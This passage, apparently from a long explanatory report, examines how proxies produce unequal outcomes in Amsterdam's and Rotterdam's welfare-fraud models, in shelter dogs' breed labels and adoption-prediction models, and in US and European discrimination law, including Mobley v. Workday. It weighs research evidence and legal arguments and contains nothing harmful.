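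The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, but the explanation of why it was running a pilot still describes the model as assessing applications better than staff and treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot's results contradict the first claim and cast doubt on the second.

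### Why the gaps reversed

The low threshold probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, so the model's scores were too high for ordinary applicants, and a threshold of 0.56 flagged too many of them. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The low threshold alone does not explain why different groups now bore more of the mistakes.

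Reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality. Overcorrection is a less convincing explanation for sex, because reweighting had left men at a disadvantage on the earlier applications. The reversal appeared when the same model was applied to new cases, which suggests that the cases or the way staff judged them had changed, or that chance played a part.

The applicants in the pilot could well have differed from the earlier ones, since the pilot came more than a year after the last of the earlier applications. A correction fitted to one set of people can fail on another, as happened when researchers moved medical models between hospitals. Even if the model's error rates within each group had stayed the same, the share of each group it wrongly flagged would have changed if the share of problem cases in that group had changed.

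Staff may also have judged cases differently in the pilot, when they were deciding on live applications, than in the earlier rechecks, which had no consequences. The city admitted that deciding what was worth investigating was open to subjective interpretation. Women and Dutch nationals were wrongly flagged more often in the pilot, as they had been under the caseworkers' process. If live investigations cleared people in these groups more often, both processes would appear biased against them, whether the model or caseworkers had chosen the cases. The match could also be a coincidence.

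The pilot lasted a few months, so chance is hard to rule out, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22%. If, for example, 60 of 600 men and 73 of 600 women had been wrongly flagged, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but z would be only 1.2, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Leaving out the protected attribute

Amsterdam's first model shows that a short list of features without nationality can still produce large gaps by nationality. The city found the gaps only because it could link the results to applicants' nationality, and it needed the same information to reweight the data. If the city had deleted nationality from its records, the first model would have had the same gaps, but nobody could have measured them.

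Removing more features does not reliably solve the problem either. Versluis trained variants of the Rotterdam model on synthetic records and examined 13 invented profiles, such as a single mother with money problems. When one variant left out the features most closely associated with these profiles' overrepresentation among the highest scores, some profiles appeared less often in the top 10%, but others more often. Reducing the influence of unusual records gave more balanced results. The evidence is limited because the thesis had no real fraud outcomes and some profiles matched very few records.

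Rotterdam's use of sex as an input is still hard to defend. The edited copies show that being recorded as a woman was enough on its own to raise a person's risk score. A city can stop that direct effect by removing the field, but it then has to measure the gaps again on new cases and compare them with the gaps that arise when caseworkers make the selection instead.

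## Shelter dogs, breed labels and predicted adoption

Most dogs in US animal shelters are mixed breed, and staff often know nothing about their parents. Staff usually judge a dog's breed from its size, coat and build, and write it on the card that visitors read. Visitors then use the breed to guess how the dog will behave. The label therefore serves as a proxy for temperament, although it is based only on the dog's looks. It can affect how long the dog waits for a home and whether it lives. This setting is useful for research because an experimenter can change a dog's label without changing the dog.

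### How accurate the labels are

Gunter, Barber and Wynne (2018), in *A canine identity crisis*, tested the DNA of 919 dogs at shelters in Phoenix and San Diego. Only 4.9% were purebred, and most had at least two identifiable breeds in their recent ancestry. For 384 of the San Diego dogs, the researchers compared the results with the one or two breeds that staff had recorded. Staff named at least one breed correctly for 67.7% of the dogs but both breeds for only 10.4%, and more than half of those complete matches were purebred.

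Staff were better at recognising pit bulls, a loose name for several breeds, such as the American Staffordshire Terrier, and their mixes:

| DNA result | Labelled pit bull | Labelled something else |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter pit bull | 87 | 27 |
| No pit-bull ancestry | 4 | 266 |

If the DNA test is right, staff missed 24% of the pit bulls, and only 4% of the dogs they labelled pit bull had no pit-bull ancestry. Most of the dogs they missed were only a quarter pit bull. These staff had breed guides, so staff at other shelters may do worse. In an earlier Florida study, half of the dogs labelled pit bull had no pit-bull ancestry.

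Even a correct label is a weak guide to behaviour. Gunter and colleagues cite two large studies of purebred dogs in which temperament varied widely within breeds, and they knew of no experiment showing that a particular breed in a mixed dog's ancestry affects its temperament. Breed still provides some information. In one survey, owners of pit bulls reported more aggression towards unfamiliar dogs than owners of other breeds did, but only slightly more aggression towards strangers than average.

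### Longer waits for dogs labelled pit bull

In *What's in a Name?*, Gunter, Barber and Wynne (2016) asked whether the label itself puts adopters off. They matched 15 dogs that the Phoenix shelter had labelled pit bull with 15 lookalikes labelled as other breeds. The dogs labelled pit bull had waited 42 days on average, and the lookalikes 13. Yet when 39 visitors who wanted to adopt saw photographs of the dogs without labels, they rated the two groups as equally attractive.

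The label is a plausible explanation, but it was not assigned at random. A researcher chose the pairs from photographs, while staff had seen the live dogs and may have noticed differences in build or behaviour. The comparison also leaves out any dog that died in the shelter, because all 30 dogs had found homes.

A second experiment did assign labels at random. Fifty-one visitors watched silent videos of ten dogs, first without breed labels and then with either the shelter's label or the matched dog's label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pit-bull label lowered a dog's average rating from 0.58 to 0.51, while the other breed labels made no difference. This is good evidence that the words "pit bull" make a dog less appealing, though the experiment used only ten dogs and measured ratings rather than adoptions.

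A dog's looks also affect how people judge it when no breed label is given. When 228 students and Reddit users rated unlabelled photographs of three dogs, they scored the pit bull's apparent aggressiveness at 3.0 out of 6 and both the Labrador's and the Border Collie's at 1.8. There was only one dog per breed, so the difference may reflect the individual dogs more than their breeds. The pit bull's score fell to about 2.5 when it was pictured beside an elderly woman, although its posture may also have differed in that picture.

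The DNA study also found that dogs with pit-bull ancestry waited longer to be adopted, 37.5 days on average compared with 19.7 for other dogs. In San Diego, the wait grew with the share of pit-bull ancestry, but in Phoenix it did not. Adopters cannot see DNA, so they must have been reacting to the label, to the dog's looks or behaviour, or to some combination. If the label were removed, they could still react to looks and behaviour.

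### Taking the label off the card

In February 2014 Orange County Animal Services, a public shelter in Orlando, Florida, removed breeds from its kennel cards and online profiles. Gunter and colleagues compared the year before with the year after:

| Breed group | Adoptions and other live exits | Change | Average wait of adopted dogs (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit bulls | 1,397 to 1,813 | +30% | 11.4 to 9.9 |
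| Non-sporting | 337 to 411 | +22% | 8.2 to 7.3 |
| Herding | 383 to 439 | +15% | 8.6 to 7.1 |
| Other terriers | 350 to 399 | +14% | 7.8 to 6.9 |
| Working | 367 to 402 | +10% | 9.1 to 7.3 |
| Hounds | 406 to 425 | +5% | 8.2 to 7.5 |
| Toy | 1,124 to 1,169 | +4% | 7.5 to 6.8 |
| Sporting | 858 to 845 | −2% | 8.3 to 8.0 |

The share of pit bulls adopted rose from 52% to 64%, and the share euthanised fell by about as much. Boxers, mastiffs and Dobermans accounted for most of the gain among working dogs. The paper reports an increase in every group, but its counts show a small fall for sporting dogs, which include Labradors.

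Pit bulls gained the most, as one would expect if their label had made them harder to place. But after removing the labels, the shelter also advertised its animals more and stayed open longer. Those changes could explain the general improvement, including the 7% rise in live exits among all the other dogs. They could also explain some of the pit bulls' larger gain if the advertising featured them or if the dogs that were hardest to place benefited most from extra visitors.

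*A label's a label, no matter the dog* (Cohen, Chodorow and Byosiere, 2020) covers 2,246 dogs at Bideawee, a private shelter with three sites in and around New York City. After Bideawee took breeds off its adoption cards, the mean stay fell from 34.9 to 26.6 days and the median from 30.3 to 19.0. Adopters returned 6% of dogs in both periods, so there was no sign that they chose less suitable dogs without breed labels.

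However, the mix of dogs had changed. The share that arrived unhealthy fell from 10% to 1%, which could have shortened the average stay. The share of small dogs fell from 63% to 38%. The study reports no results by breed, so it cannot show whether pit bulls benefited more than other dogs. It also leaves out dogs that were still at the shelter when each period ended.

Neither study followed a similar shelter that kept its labels. A shelter could get much better evidence by leaving the breed off a random half of its cards.

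### Rules based on breed

A breed label can continue to affect a dog after adoption. Cohen and colleagues report that, as of 2020, New York's public housing authority barred Dobermans, pit bulls and Rottweilers, including mixes, and that private landlords could ask for a dog's shelter paperwork and refuse the dog because of its recorded breed. About 300 US cities, towns and regions had breed-specific legislation. A tenant may therefore avoid a dog labelled pit bull out of worry about the landlord's response rather than the dog's behaviour.

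Removing the label would help with a landlord who relies on paperwork, but not with a local ban that identifies pit bulls by their physical characteristics, as several in the United States do. The safety case for such bans is weak. Gunter and colleagues cite studies in Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Italy in which breed bans failed to reduce bites.

### Replacing breed with personality

Some shelters now describe a dog's personality alongside or instead of its breed. Archer, Hall and Andrukonis (2025), in *The role of breed and personality descriptions*, asked 1,171 people to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to adopt dogs in photographs. Some photographs came with a breed label, some with one of nine descriptions, and some with both or neither.

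Breed labels lowered the ratings by only 1.89 points on average. Descriptions such as "affectionate" and "calm" raised them, while "energetic" lowered them. "Lab mix" raised ratings, and five other labels lowered them, including "Chihuahua mix" and "Chow mix". The pit-bull label had no detectable effect, although it did in the video experiment. Archer and colleagues suggest that people answering a survey may not think about landlords or insurance. The results for individual breeds are also uncertain, because the researchers tested 20 labels without correcting for the number of tests.

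The presence of a label, the description and the survey's location together explained 2% of the variation in ratings. Differences between participants explained 44%, and the particular picture explained 6%. Most participants were women who already owned a dog, and 91% answered online. The study measured interest, so it cannot show how many more dogs would find homes.

The researchers also assigned the descriptions at random, so a dog described as "calm" was no more likely to be calm than any other. That is right for an experiment, but a shelter that did the same would replace one unreliable guide to temperament with another. Archer and colleagues warn that adopters with unrealistic expectations are more likely to return a dog.

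Formal behaviour tests are not an easy solution either. Cohen and colleagues cite a review that puts the tests' average rate of false positives at 63.8%. From their wording, this seems to be a false discovery rate, meaning the share of dogs reported to have a problem who did not have one.

### Scoring the photograph

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian adoption website, supplied photographs for a 2021 competition to predict an animal's "Pawpularity", a score from 0 to 100 based on how often people viewed the animal's profile. The competition was meant to help rescuers choose better pictures. Because the score is based on views, a model trained on it predicts how much attention a profile will get rather than whether the animal will be adopted.

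*PETS-SWINF* (Wang and Liu, 2022) describes an entry that ranked 18th of 3,537 teams. Its typical error (root mean square) was 17.7 points. The 9,912 training images included 54 duplicates with different scores, which shows that something besides the picture affects how many people view a profile. Wang and Liu suggest that one such factor is when the profile first appeared. Adding details such as whether the photograph was blurred or included a person reduced the error by less than 0.05 points.

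A photograph also shows the animal's coat, size and apparent breed, and the model could use any of them. The paper does not test whether it does. If a website ranked profiles by these scores, dogs that visitors had overlooked would become even harder to find. Using the score to compare photographs of the same dog would avoid that problem, because the dog's breed and coat stay the same.

### Predicting how long an animal will wait

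Other models work from written records. *Enhance Modality Robustness in Text-Centric Multimodal Alignment with Adversarial Prompting* (2024) reproduces a PetFinder.my record for Filo, a six-year-old mixed-breed stray, which lists the dog's breed, colours, size, fur length, health and adoption fee. In *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025), a language model predicted that Filo would probably wait more than three months to be adopted. One reason in its output was that younger pets find homes faster, but the stated reasons may not be what produced the prediction. Changing only the breed or colour in the record and running the model again would show whether either affects the prediction.

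Bradley and Rajendran (2021), in *Increasing adoption rates at animal shelters*, trained models on 114,256 records of cats and dogs from several US states. The inputs included colour, sex, age and breed, which the researchers reduced to three sizes. The models classified each animal's length of stay as low, medium, high or "very high". Age, size and a multicoloured coat were among the strongest predictors. The best model identified 71% of the animals in the "very high" category, and 79% of the animals it placed in that category belonged there.

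However, that category includes every animal that a shelter euthanised, no matter how soon after arrival, so it does not measure how long animals waited. In these data, euthanised dogs had stayed about 10 days on average and adopted dogs about 21 or 22. The model was therefore predicting which animals shelters had killed, for reasons that could include illness, aggression or lack of space, and classed them as lacking demand.

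Shelter policy can badly distort adoption records. *Factors Associated with High Live Release for Dogs* describes a 1998 study of an Ohio shelter that did not offer pit bulls for adoption. The researchers left pit bulls out of their analysis. A model trained on the shelter's full records would have learned to predict that pit bulls would not be adopted, regardless of whether anyone wanted to adopt them.

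Bradley and Rajendran want to use the forecasts to move animals to places where they would find homes sooner. Their proposed method, which they had not yet tried, would choose the shelter with the lowest value of:

penalty = w₁ × d₁/f₁ + w₂ × d₂/f₂

Here d₁ is how far the predicted stay exceeds a target, d₂ is how far the transport cost exceeds its target, f₁ and f₂ put the two on a common scale, and w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. A separate limit rules out any shelter where the predicted stay is too long. If an animal's predicted stay is over that limit at every shelter, the equations have no solution, so the method could find no place for the animals that most need help.

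No one appears to have published an audit of a model that a shelter uses to make decisions about individual animals. Shelter Animals Count, a US data organisation, uses machine learning, but for national estimates. *Predicting Dog Adoptions Using a Machine Learning Model* (2026) is an undergraduate project. The evidence on shelter models therefore comes from prototypes and proposals, and nobody has shown whether a deployed model treats dogs fairly.

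### When a classifier learns the coat

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, showed how easily coat colour can become a shortcut. They trained an image classifier to tell dogs from cats using 10,047 pictures in which every dog was light and every cat was dark. They then tested it on an ordinary mix of pictures and on a set with the colours reversed. They also trained a second classifier on the reversed set:

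| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Light dogs and dark cats | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| Dark dogs and light cats | 85.2% | 66.5% |

A classifier that used only colour would have got every reversed picture wrong, so both must also have learned something about shape. But colour clearly affected their answers, which would have been hard to tell from the 92.5% score on ordinary pictures.

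Converting the pictures to greyscale raised the first classifier's accuracy on reversed pictures only to 83.7%, because a light dog still looks light in grey. In their own method, the researchers trained a second network to guess the animal's colour from the classifier's internal features, and trained the classifier to make that guess fail. This raised accuracy to 90.3% on the reversed pictures and 96.4% on ordinary ones.

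The method requires knowing which shortcut to look for. It also worked less well when the same researchers tried to remove age from a model that predicts sex from faces, where age and sex are harder to separate. Colour is irrelevant to whether an animal is a dog, but it may affect how soon someone adopts it, so removing colour from an adoption model could make the forecast less accurate.

### How a forecast can fulfil itself

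An invented example shows how a forecast can help to bring about what it predicts. A shelter has 100 dogs with label A and 100 with label B, all equally appealing. A dog has a 60% chance of adoption within a month if the shelter features it on its website and a 40% chance if not. In the first year, staff feature 80 of the A dogs and 20 of the B dogs. The shelter then trains a model on the results and uses it to choose which 100 dogs to feature:

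| | A dogs featured | B dogs featured | A dogs adopted | B dogs adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff choose | 80 | 20 | 56 | 44 |
| Model picks the likeliest to find homes | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The gap widens from 12 dogs to 20, although adopters have no preference between the labels. The new records seem to confirm the forecast, and the next model will predict a larger advantage for A. The shelter gains nothing, since 100 dogs find homes either way.

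If the shelter instead featured the dogs with the worst forecasts, 60 B dogs and 40 A dogs would be adopted. The forecast would look wrong, even though the B dogs had benefited from it. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether such a model helps. To measure how featuring a dog affects its chance of adoption, the shelter would have to choose some of the featured dogs at random.

*Factors Associated with Shelter Dog Euthanasia versus Live Release* notes that shelters can euthanise dogs they believe are unlikely to find a home. Nobody can then find out whether those dogs would have been adopted. The same paper suggests that knowing which physical traits are associated with poor outcomes may help staff allocate resources more objectively, and *Phenotypic Characteristics Associated with Shelter Dog Adoption in the United States* aims to support "more objective, phenotype-based outcome decisions".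 But past outcomes also reflect adopters' prejudices and shelters' own policies, so they are a good reason to give at-risk dogs extra help but a poor reason to euthanise them.

### Which fairness measures carry over

Measures that compare outcomes between groups work for dogs much as they do for people, but the result depends on which outcome is compared. *Housing-related companion animal relinquishment across 21 animal shelters in the United States* covers animals whose owners gave them up because of housing problems. Shelters found adopters for 67% of the pit bulls and 73% of the other dogs, an impact ratio of 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But the shelters euthanised 13% of the pit bulls and 5% of the other dogs, a rate 2.6 times as high for pit bulls.

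An auditor can also compare a forecast's error rates across coat colours or breed labels. For example, among dogs that would have found a home within a month, the auditor can check whether the model wrongly predicted a long wait for a larger share of black dogs than of other dogs. The result is uncertain if shelters euthanised some dogs, because nobody knows how long those dogs would have waited.

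*The mLOS Open-Source Software for Analyzing Length of Stay in Animal Shelters* explains that the usual calculation of waiting time counts only animals that left during the period. Suppose ten dogs with label A all find homes after 20 days. Of ten dogs with label B, five find homes after 10 days and five are still waiting after 100. The usual average is 20 days for A and 10 for B, so B appears to do better even though half its dogs are still waiting.

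Mavrovouniotis (2026), in *Use of Kaplan-Meier and Cox regressions*, recommends methods from survival analysis, which include the animals still waiting. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still waiting after day t is:

S(t) = product over all days i up to t of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of dogs waiting at the start of day i and dᵢ is the number that leave that day. In the example, it falls to zero for A on day 20 but stays at 0.5 for B from day 10 onwards. When the question is how long dogs wait for adoption, deaths need a separate count. Otherwise a shelter could shorten its average stay by euthanising dogs sooner.

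A fair comparison may also have to hold breed constant, because pooling breeds could confuse the effects of colour with those of breed. *Picture Perfect Pups*, a study of online rescue profiles, found no significant difference in length of stay between black Labradors and Labradors of any other colour. Black Staffordshire bull terriers, however, found homes about four days sooner than brindle ones.

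An auditor has to choose whether to group dogs by the shelter's breed label, a DNA test or someone's judgement of their looks. The auditor needs the label to study prejudice against the words "pit bull", and ratings of unlabelled photographs to study prejudice against the dogs' appearance.

Safeguards that depend on the subject taking part do not work for dogs. A dog cannot consent to the use of its photograph, assert a legal right or use an explanation to contest a decision. People have to act on its behalf, for instance by requiring a second member of staff to review any decision to euthanise a dog after a model predicts that it is unlikely to be adopted. Explanations are still useful to that reviewer and to adopters.

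### Whether animals can suffer discrimination

Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Speciesist bias in AI* that AI systems can discriminate against animals. They define discrimination as unjust or prejudicial treatment of different categories of individuals, and count species as one of these categories. Animals that feel pain and pleasure have an interest in avoiding pain and experiencing pleasure. If similar interests deserve equal consideration, giving an animal's interests less weight because of its species is arbitrary, much as racism is. The paper focuses on farmed animals and pets with similar capacities, such as pigs and dogs.

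The researchers tested several systems, all now old. Delphi, a model built to make moral judgements, classified killing a cat or dog as wrong but killing a pig or chicken as okay. Four of five image classifiers were much less accurate on hens and pigs in factory farms than on free-range ones, probably because their training pictures mostly showed animals outdoors.

Hagendorff and colleagues concede that such outputs accurately reflect what most people think and do, and that there is less consensus about animals than about human rights. But they think a model should reflect the world as it ought to be. This view will persuade only people who already agree with them about how animals ought to be treated.

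The opposing view comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that animals do not count morally for their own sake. Cruelty to them is wrong because it weakens people's compassion for one another. On that view, a shelter cannot wrong a dog by mislabelling it, though it can mislead the adopter. Others hold that animals matter but that harm to humans is much more serious.

A complaint about breed labels compares one dog with another, so it does not require valuing dogs equally with people. If two dogs have the same temperament and one dies because staff wrote "pit bull" on its card, the shelter has treated similar cases differently. Anyone who thinks a dog's life matters at all has a reason to object on the dog's behalf. A strict Kantian could still object that the label wasted kennel space and led a family to pass over a suitable pet.

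## What discrimination law says about proxies and appearance

Discrimination law does not forbid proxies as such. A rejected applicant usually has to show either that a protected attribute was the reason for the decision or that the employer's method put a protected group at a disadvantage without enough justification. Evidence that a model relies on a proxy helps with both claims but rarely proves either. In the United States, the federal government is abandoning the second kind of claim while some states are extending it to AI.

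### Proving disparate treatment

The main US statute on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability. To prove disparate treatment, an applicant must show that the employer acted because of a protected attribute. If the employer used a proxy, the applicant must show that the employer used it because it tracks a protected group.

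In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company dismissed a 62-year-old shortly before his pension rights took effect. The Supreme Court held that length of service is distinct from age, so dismissing somebody to save on a pension is not in itself age discrimination. But the Court left room for a claim against an employer that targets people close to a pension because it assumes they are older.

Employers seldom write such motives down, so applicants rely on circumstantial evidence, such as better treatment of similar people from another group or a stated reason that turns out to be false. Motive is harder to prove when the employer uses a trained model, because there may be no person who chose the feature. In the studio-portrait example, old hiring records could show that the managers preferred group A, but not that the firm knew this when it trained a model on their decisions.

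### Proving disparate impact

Disparate impact claims began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now has three steps:

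1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The portrait model would probably fail at the second step. Its impact ratio is 0.375, and swapping the pictures shows that they cause the gap. The firm could prove that its model predicts whom past managers hired, but that is not evidence that people with studio portraits do better work.

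Evolv's commuting distance is a harder case, because it did predict how long staff would stay. The dispute would probably move to the third step. Developers can often train several models of similar accuracy on the same data, and some will have smaller gaps between groups. Suppose that, of every 100 people hired with the current model, 80 stay a year, and the impact ratio is 0.60. With a model that leaves out commuting distance, 79 stay and the ratio is 0.85. Title VII doesn't specify how close the two retention rates must be, so a court would have to decide whether losing one employee in a hundred makes the alternative less effective. The applicant also needs enough of the firm's data to find that alternative.

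Some alternatives to a discriminatory model are illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex, so an employer could not use the separate thresholds that researchers have considered for medical models. Changing a model's features or training is less clearly forbidden. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated, since it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. But the Court also said employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. This favours developers who correct a model before it scores any applicants.

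### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints. It also asked the Justice Department whether its own approach was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June.

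The opinion treats unequal results as a way to uncover hidden intent. On this reading, an employer is liable only if the circumstances suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion narrows each step of the claim:

| Step | Requirement under the opinion |
|---|---|
| Cause | The applicant must show, from the first filing onwards, that the practice itself caused the gap |
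| Business necessity | The employer needs only a practice that is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose |
| Alternative | The applicant must prove that another practice works equally well, including on cost, with less impact |

Aptitude tests, background checks and school requirements count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. Commuting distance would easily qualify as job-related. Even the firm with the portraits might argue that a professional picture shows care, but a court could call the requirement arbitrary.

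The opinion mainly argues that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It adds that a neutral-looking step is still intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Taken literally, this could make it risky to retrain a model to narrow a racial gap, as vendors such as pymetrics try to do. That reading would be hard to reconcile with what the Court said in *Ricci* about designing tests.

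*Griggs* is the obvious difficulty for the opinion, because the Court imposed liability there without finding intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that Duke Power's history of segregation created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. *Louisiana v. Callais* supports the opinion better. In that 2026 ruling, the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to require a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court could read Title VII the same way, but has not done so.

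For now, the opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and claims under state law can still proceed.

The EEOC has gone further since June. In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports on race and sex that companies with at least 100 employees have filed since 1966 (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The reports cover staff, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate an impact ratio for a hiring model, but the agency has used them to decide where to look for discrimination. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on rejecting applicants for arrests or convictions (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era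 conviction and arrest record guidance*). Its plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defends the older approach. Burrows argues that the legal test for any screening device has always been the same: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" This test suits machine learning better than a search for intent, which will miss most of the arbitrary features a model learns from data.

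### State rules that name proxies

California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one, and they forbid employers to use an automated system or a proxy that discriminates. They set no minimum correlation, so courts will have to decide how strong it must be. Evidence that an employer tested its system for bias, or failed to, is relevant to a claim or defence. Employers must keep the system's data for four years, which should help applicants examine a past decision.

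The regulations also warn that software which analyses facial expressions or tone of voice may discriminate by race, national origin, sex or disability. They define "agent" to include companies that screen applicants on an employer's behalf.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force from January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whether or not they intend it. It also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The zip code ban is clear to employers, but other features that carry the same information are left to the rule about effects.

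### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the plaintiffs argue that the college could have indicated his race. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes.

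No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern which claims can go ahead and who can join them:

| Issue | The plaintiffs' position | Workday's position | Court's decision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Workday acts as the employers' agent | It sells software, and customers decide | Claims can proceed (July 2024) |
| Intent | Workday meant to discriminate | It denies wrongdoing | Rejected |
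| Disparate impact | The tools disadvantage Black, female, older and disabled applicants | The tools assess qualifications | Claims can proceed |
| California law | It applies to Workday | The court should dismiss these claims | Claims can proceed, because Workday has its headquarters there (June 2026) |
| Joint age claim | Applicants over 40 faced the same system | Their cases differ too much | Preliminary approval (May 2025) |

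Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley does not claim Workday was his prospective employer. If the agent theory succeeds, applicants repeatedly rejected by one vendor's tool could sue that vendor instead of suing hundreds of employers separately. The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

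The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes approval of the age claim as only the first of two stages. It says this stage has a low bar and lets other applicants learn of the case and join. Workday had speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

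More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring their other claims as a class action, and on 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined, that the three tools in dispute came from two companies, and that each customer configures them separately. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

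Workday also points out that applicants report rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not. People join such a case because employers rejected them, so their accounts will describe rejection whether or not the employer had switched on a tool, which weakens this evidence. A useful comparison would need each group's rejection rates for similar jobs with and without the tools. The plaintiffs will need such evidence too, because they have to prove that the tools caused the gap between groups.

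### The complaint about Emotify

A model or test can also raise a legal problem by revealing a protected attribute, even if nobody shows a hiring gap between groups. On 6 October 2026 the ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring assessments. The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" in which applicants interpret facial expressions and match them to descriptions of emotions.

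The first of the ACLU's two allegations is that Emotify may screen out qualified autistic people. To establish this, investigators would need to know how autistic applicants score and whether reading faces matters for the job. It could matter for counselling but has little to do with most programming. The ACLU gives no scores in its announcement and bases its argument on how closely the test resembles clinical tests for autism.

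That resemblance matters more for the second allegation. Under California law and the federal Americans with Disabilities Act, employers may not ask about disabilities or require medical examinations before making a conditional job offer. California's regulations apply this rule to automated tests and games that are likely to elicit information about a disability. A breach would depend on what the test reveals, so ignoring the result would not be a defence. In the terms used for proxies, this rule restricts capacity, while most discrimination law concerns use or impact.

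The June opinion on Title VII does not cover disability law. The complaint is at an early stage, and the department has announced no findings.

### When a proxy is direct discrimination in Europe

Whether a proxy involves direct or indirect discrimination matters more in European law. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination requires no intent, and an employer can rarely justify it. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts and colleagues argue that some algorithmic proxies amount to direct discrimination.

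Their argument starts from cases in which courts treated a criterion as inextricably linked to a protected attribute. The EU's Court of Justice has held that rejecting someone for being pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. A similar link exists between marriage and sexual orientation where same-sex couples cannot marry.

UK courts treat the use of a proxy as direct discrimination only if there is an "exact correspondence" between the disadvantage and the protected attribute. Everyone the proxy disadvantages must have the attribute, but it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age did not. The rule disadvantaged only men, so it directly discriminated against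 them.

Weerts and colleagues propose a two-part test for models. First, the feature must be linked to the protected attribute. They read the cases as requiring that the person would not have had the feature but for the attribute, so a strong correlation is not enough. Second, the feature must have significantly influenced the worse result. If both hold, the firm generally cannot defend the model by showing that the feature improves its predictions.

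The test would cover a model that marks down degrees from women's colleges, but not the portrait model, because 100 of the 450 people who send snapshots belong to group A. The portrait model could still be indirect discrimination. The test probably wouldn't cover Rotterdam's language variables either, since some people born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. The Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* that country of birth is not enough by itself to establish ethnic origin.

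Weerts and colleagues infer the rule from the cases, but no court has stated it, which makes it the weakest part of the argument. In *WABE*, the Court of Justice said that a workplace ban on conspicuous, large religious or political signs can be direct discrimination, because some religions require such signs. Yet the ban also affects people with large political badges, so it does not meet the UK test. Judges also reject some claims that pass the "but for" test. A UK tribunal dismissed the claim of a woman whose manager fired her after their relationship ended. It held that the break-up was the reason and her sex was only part of the background.

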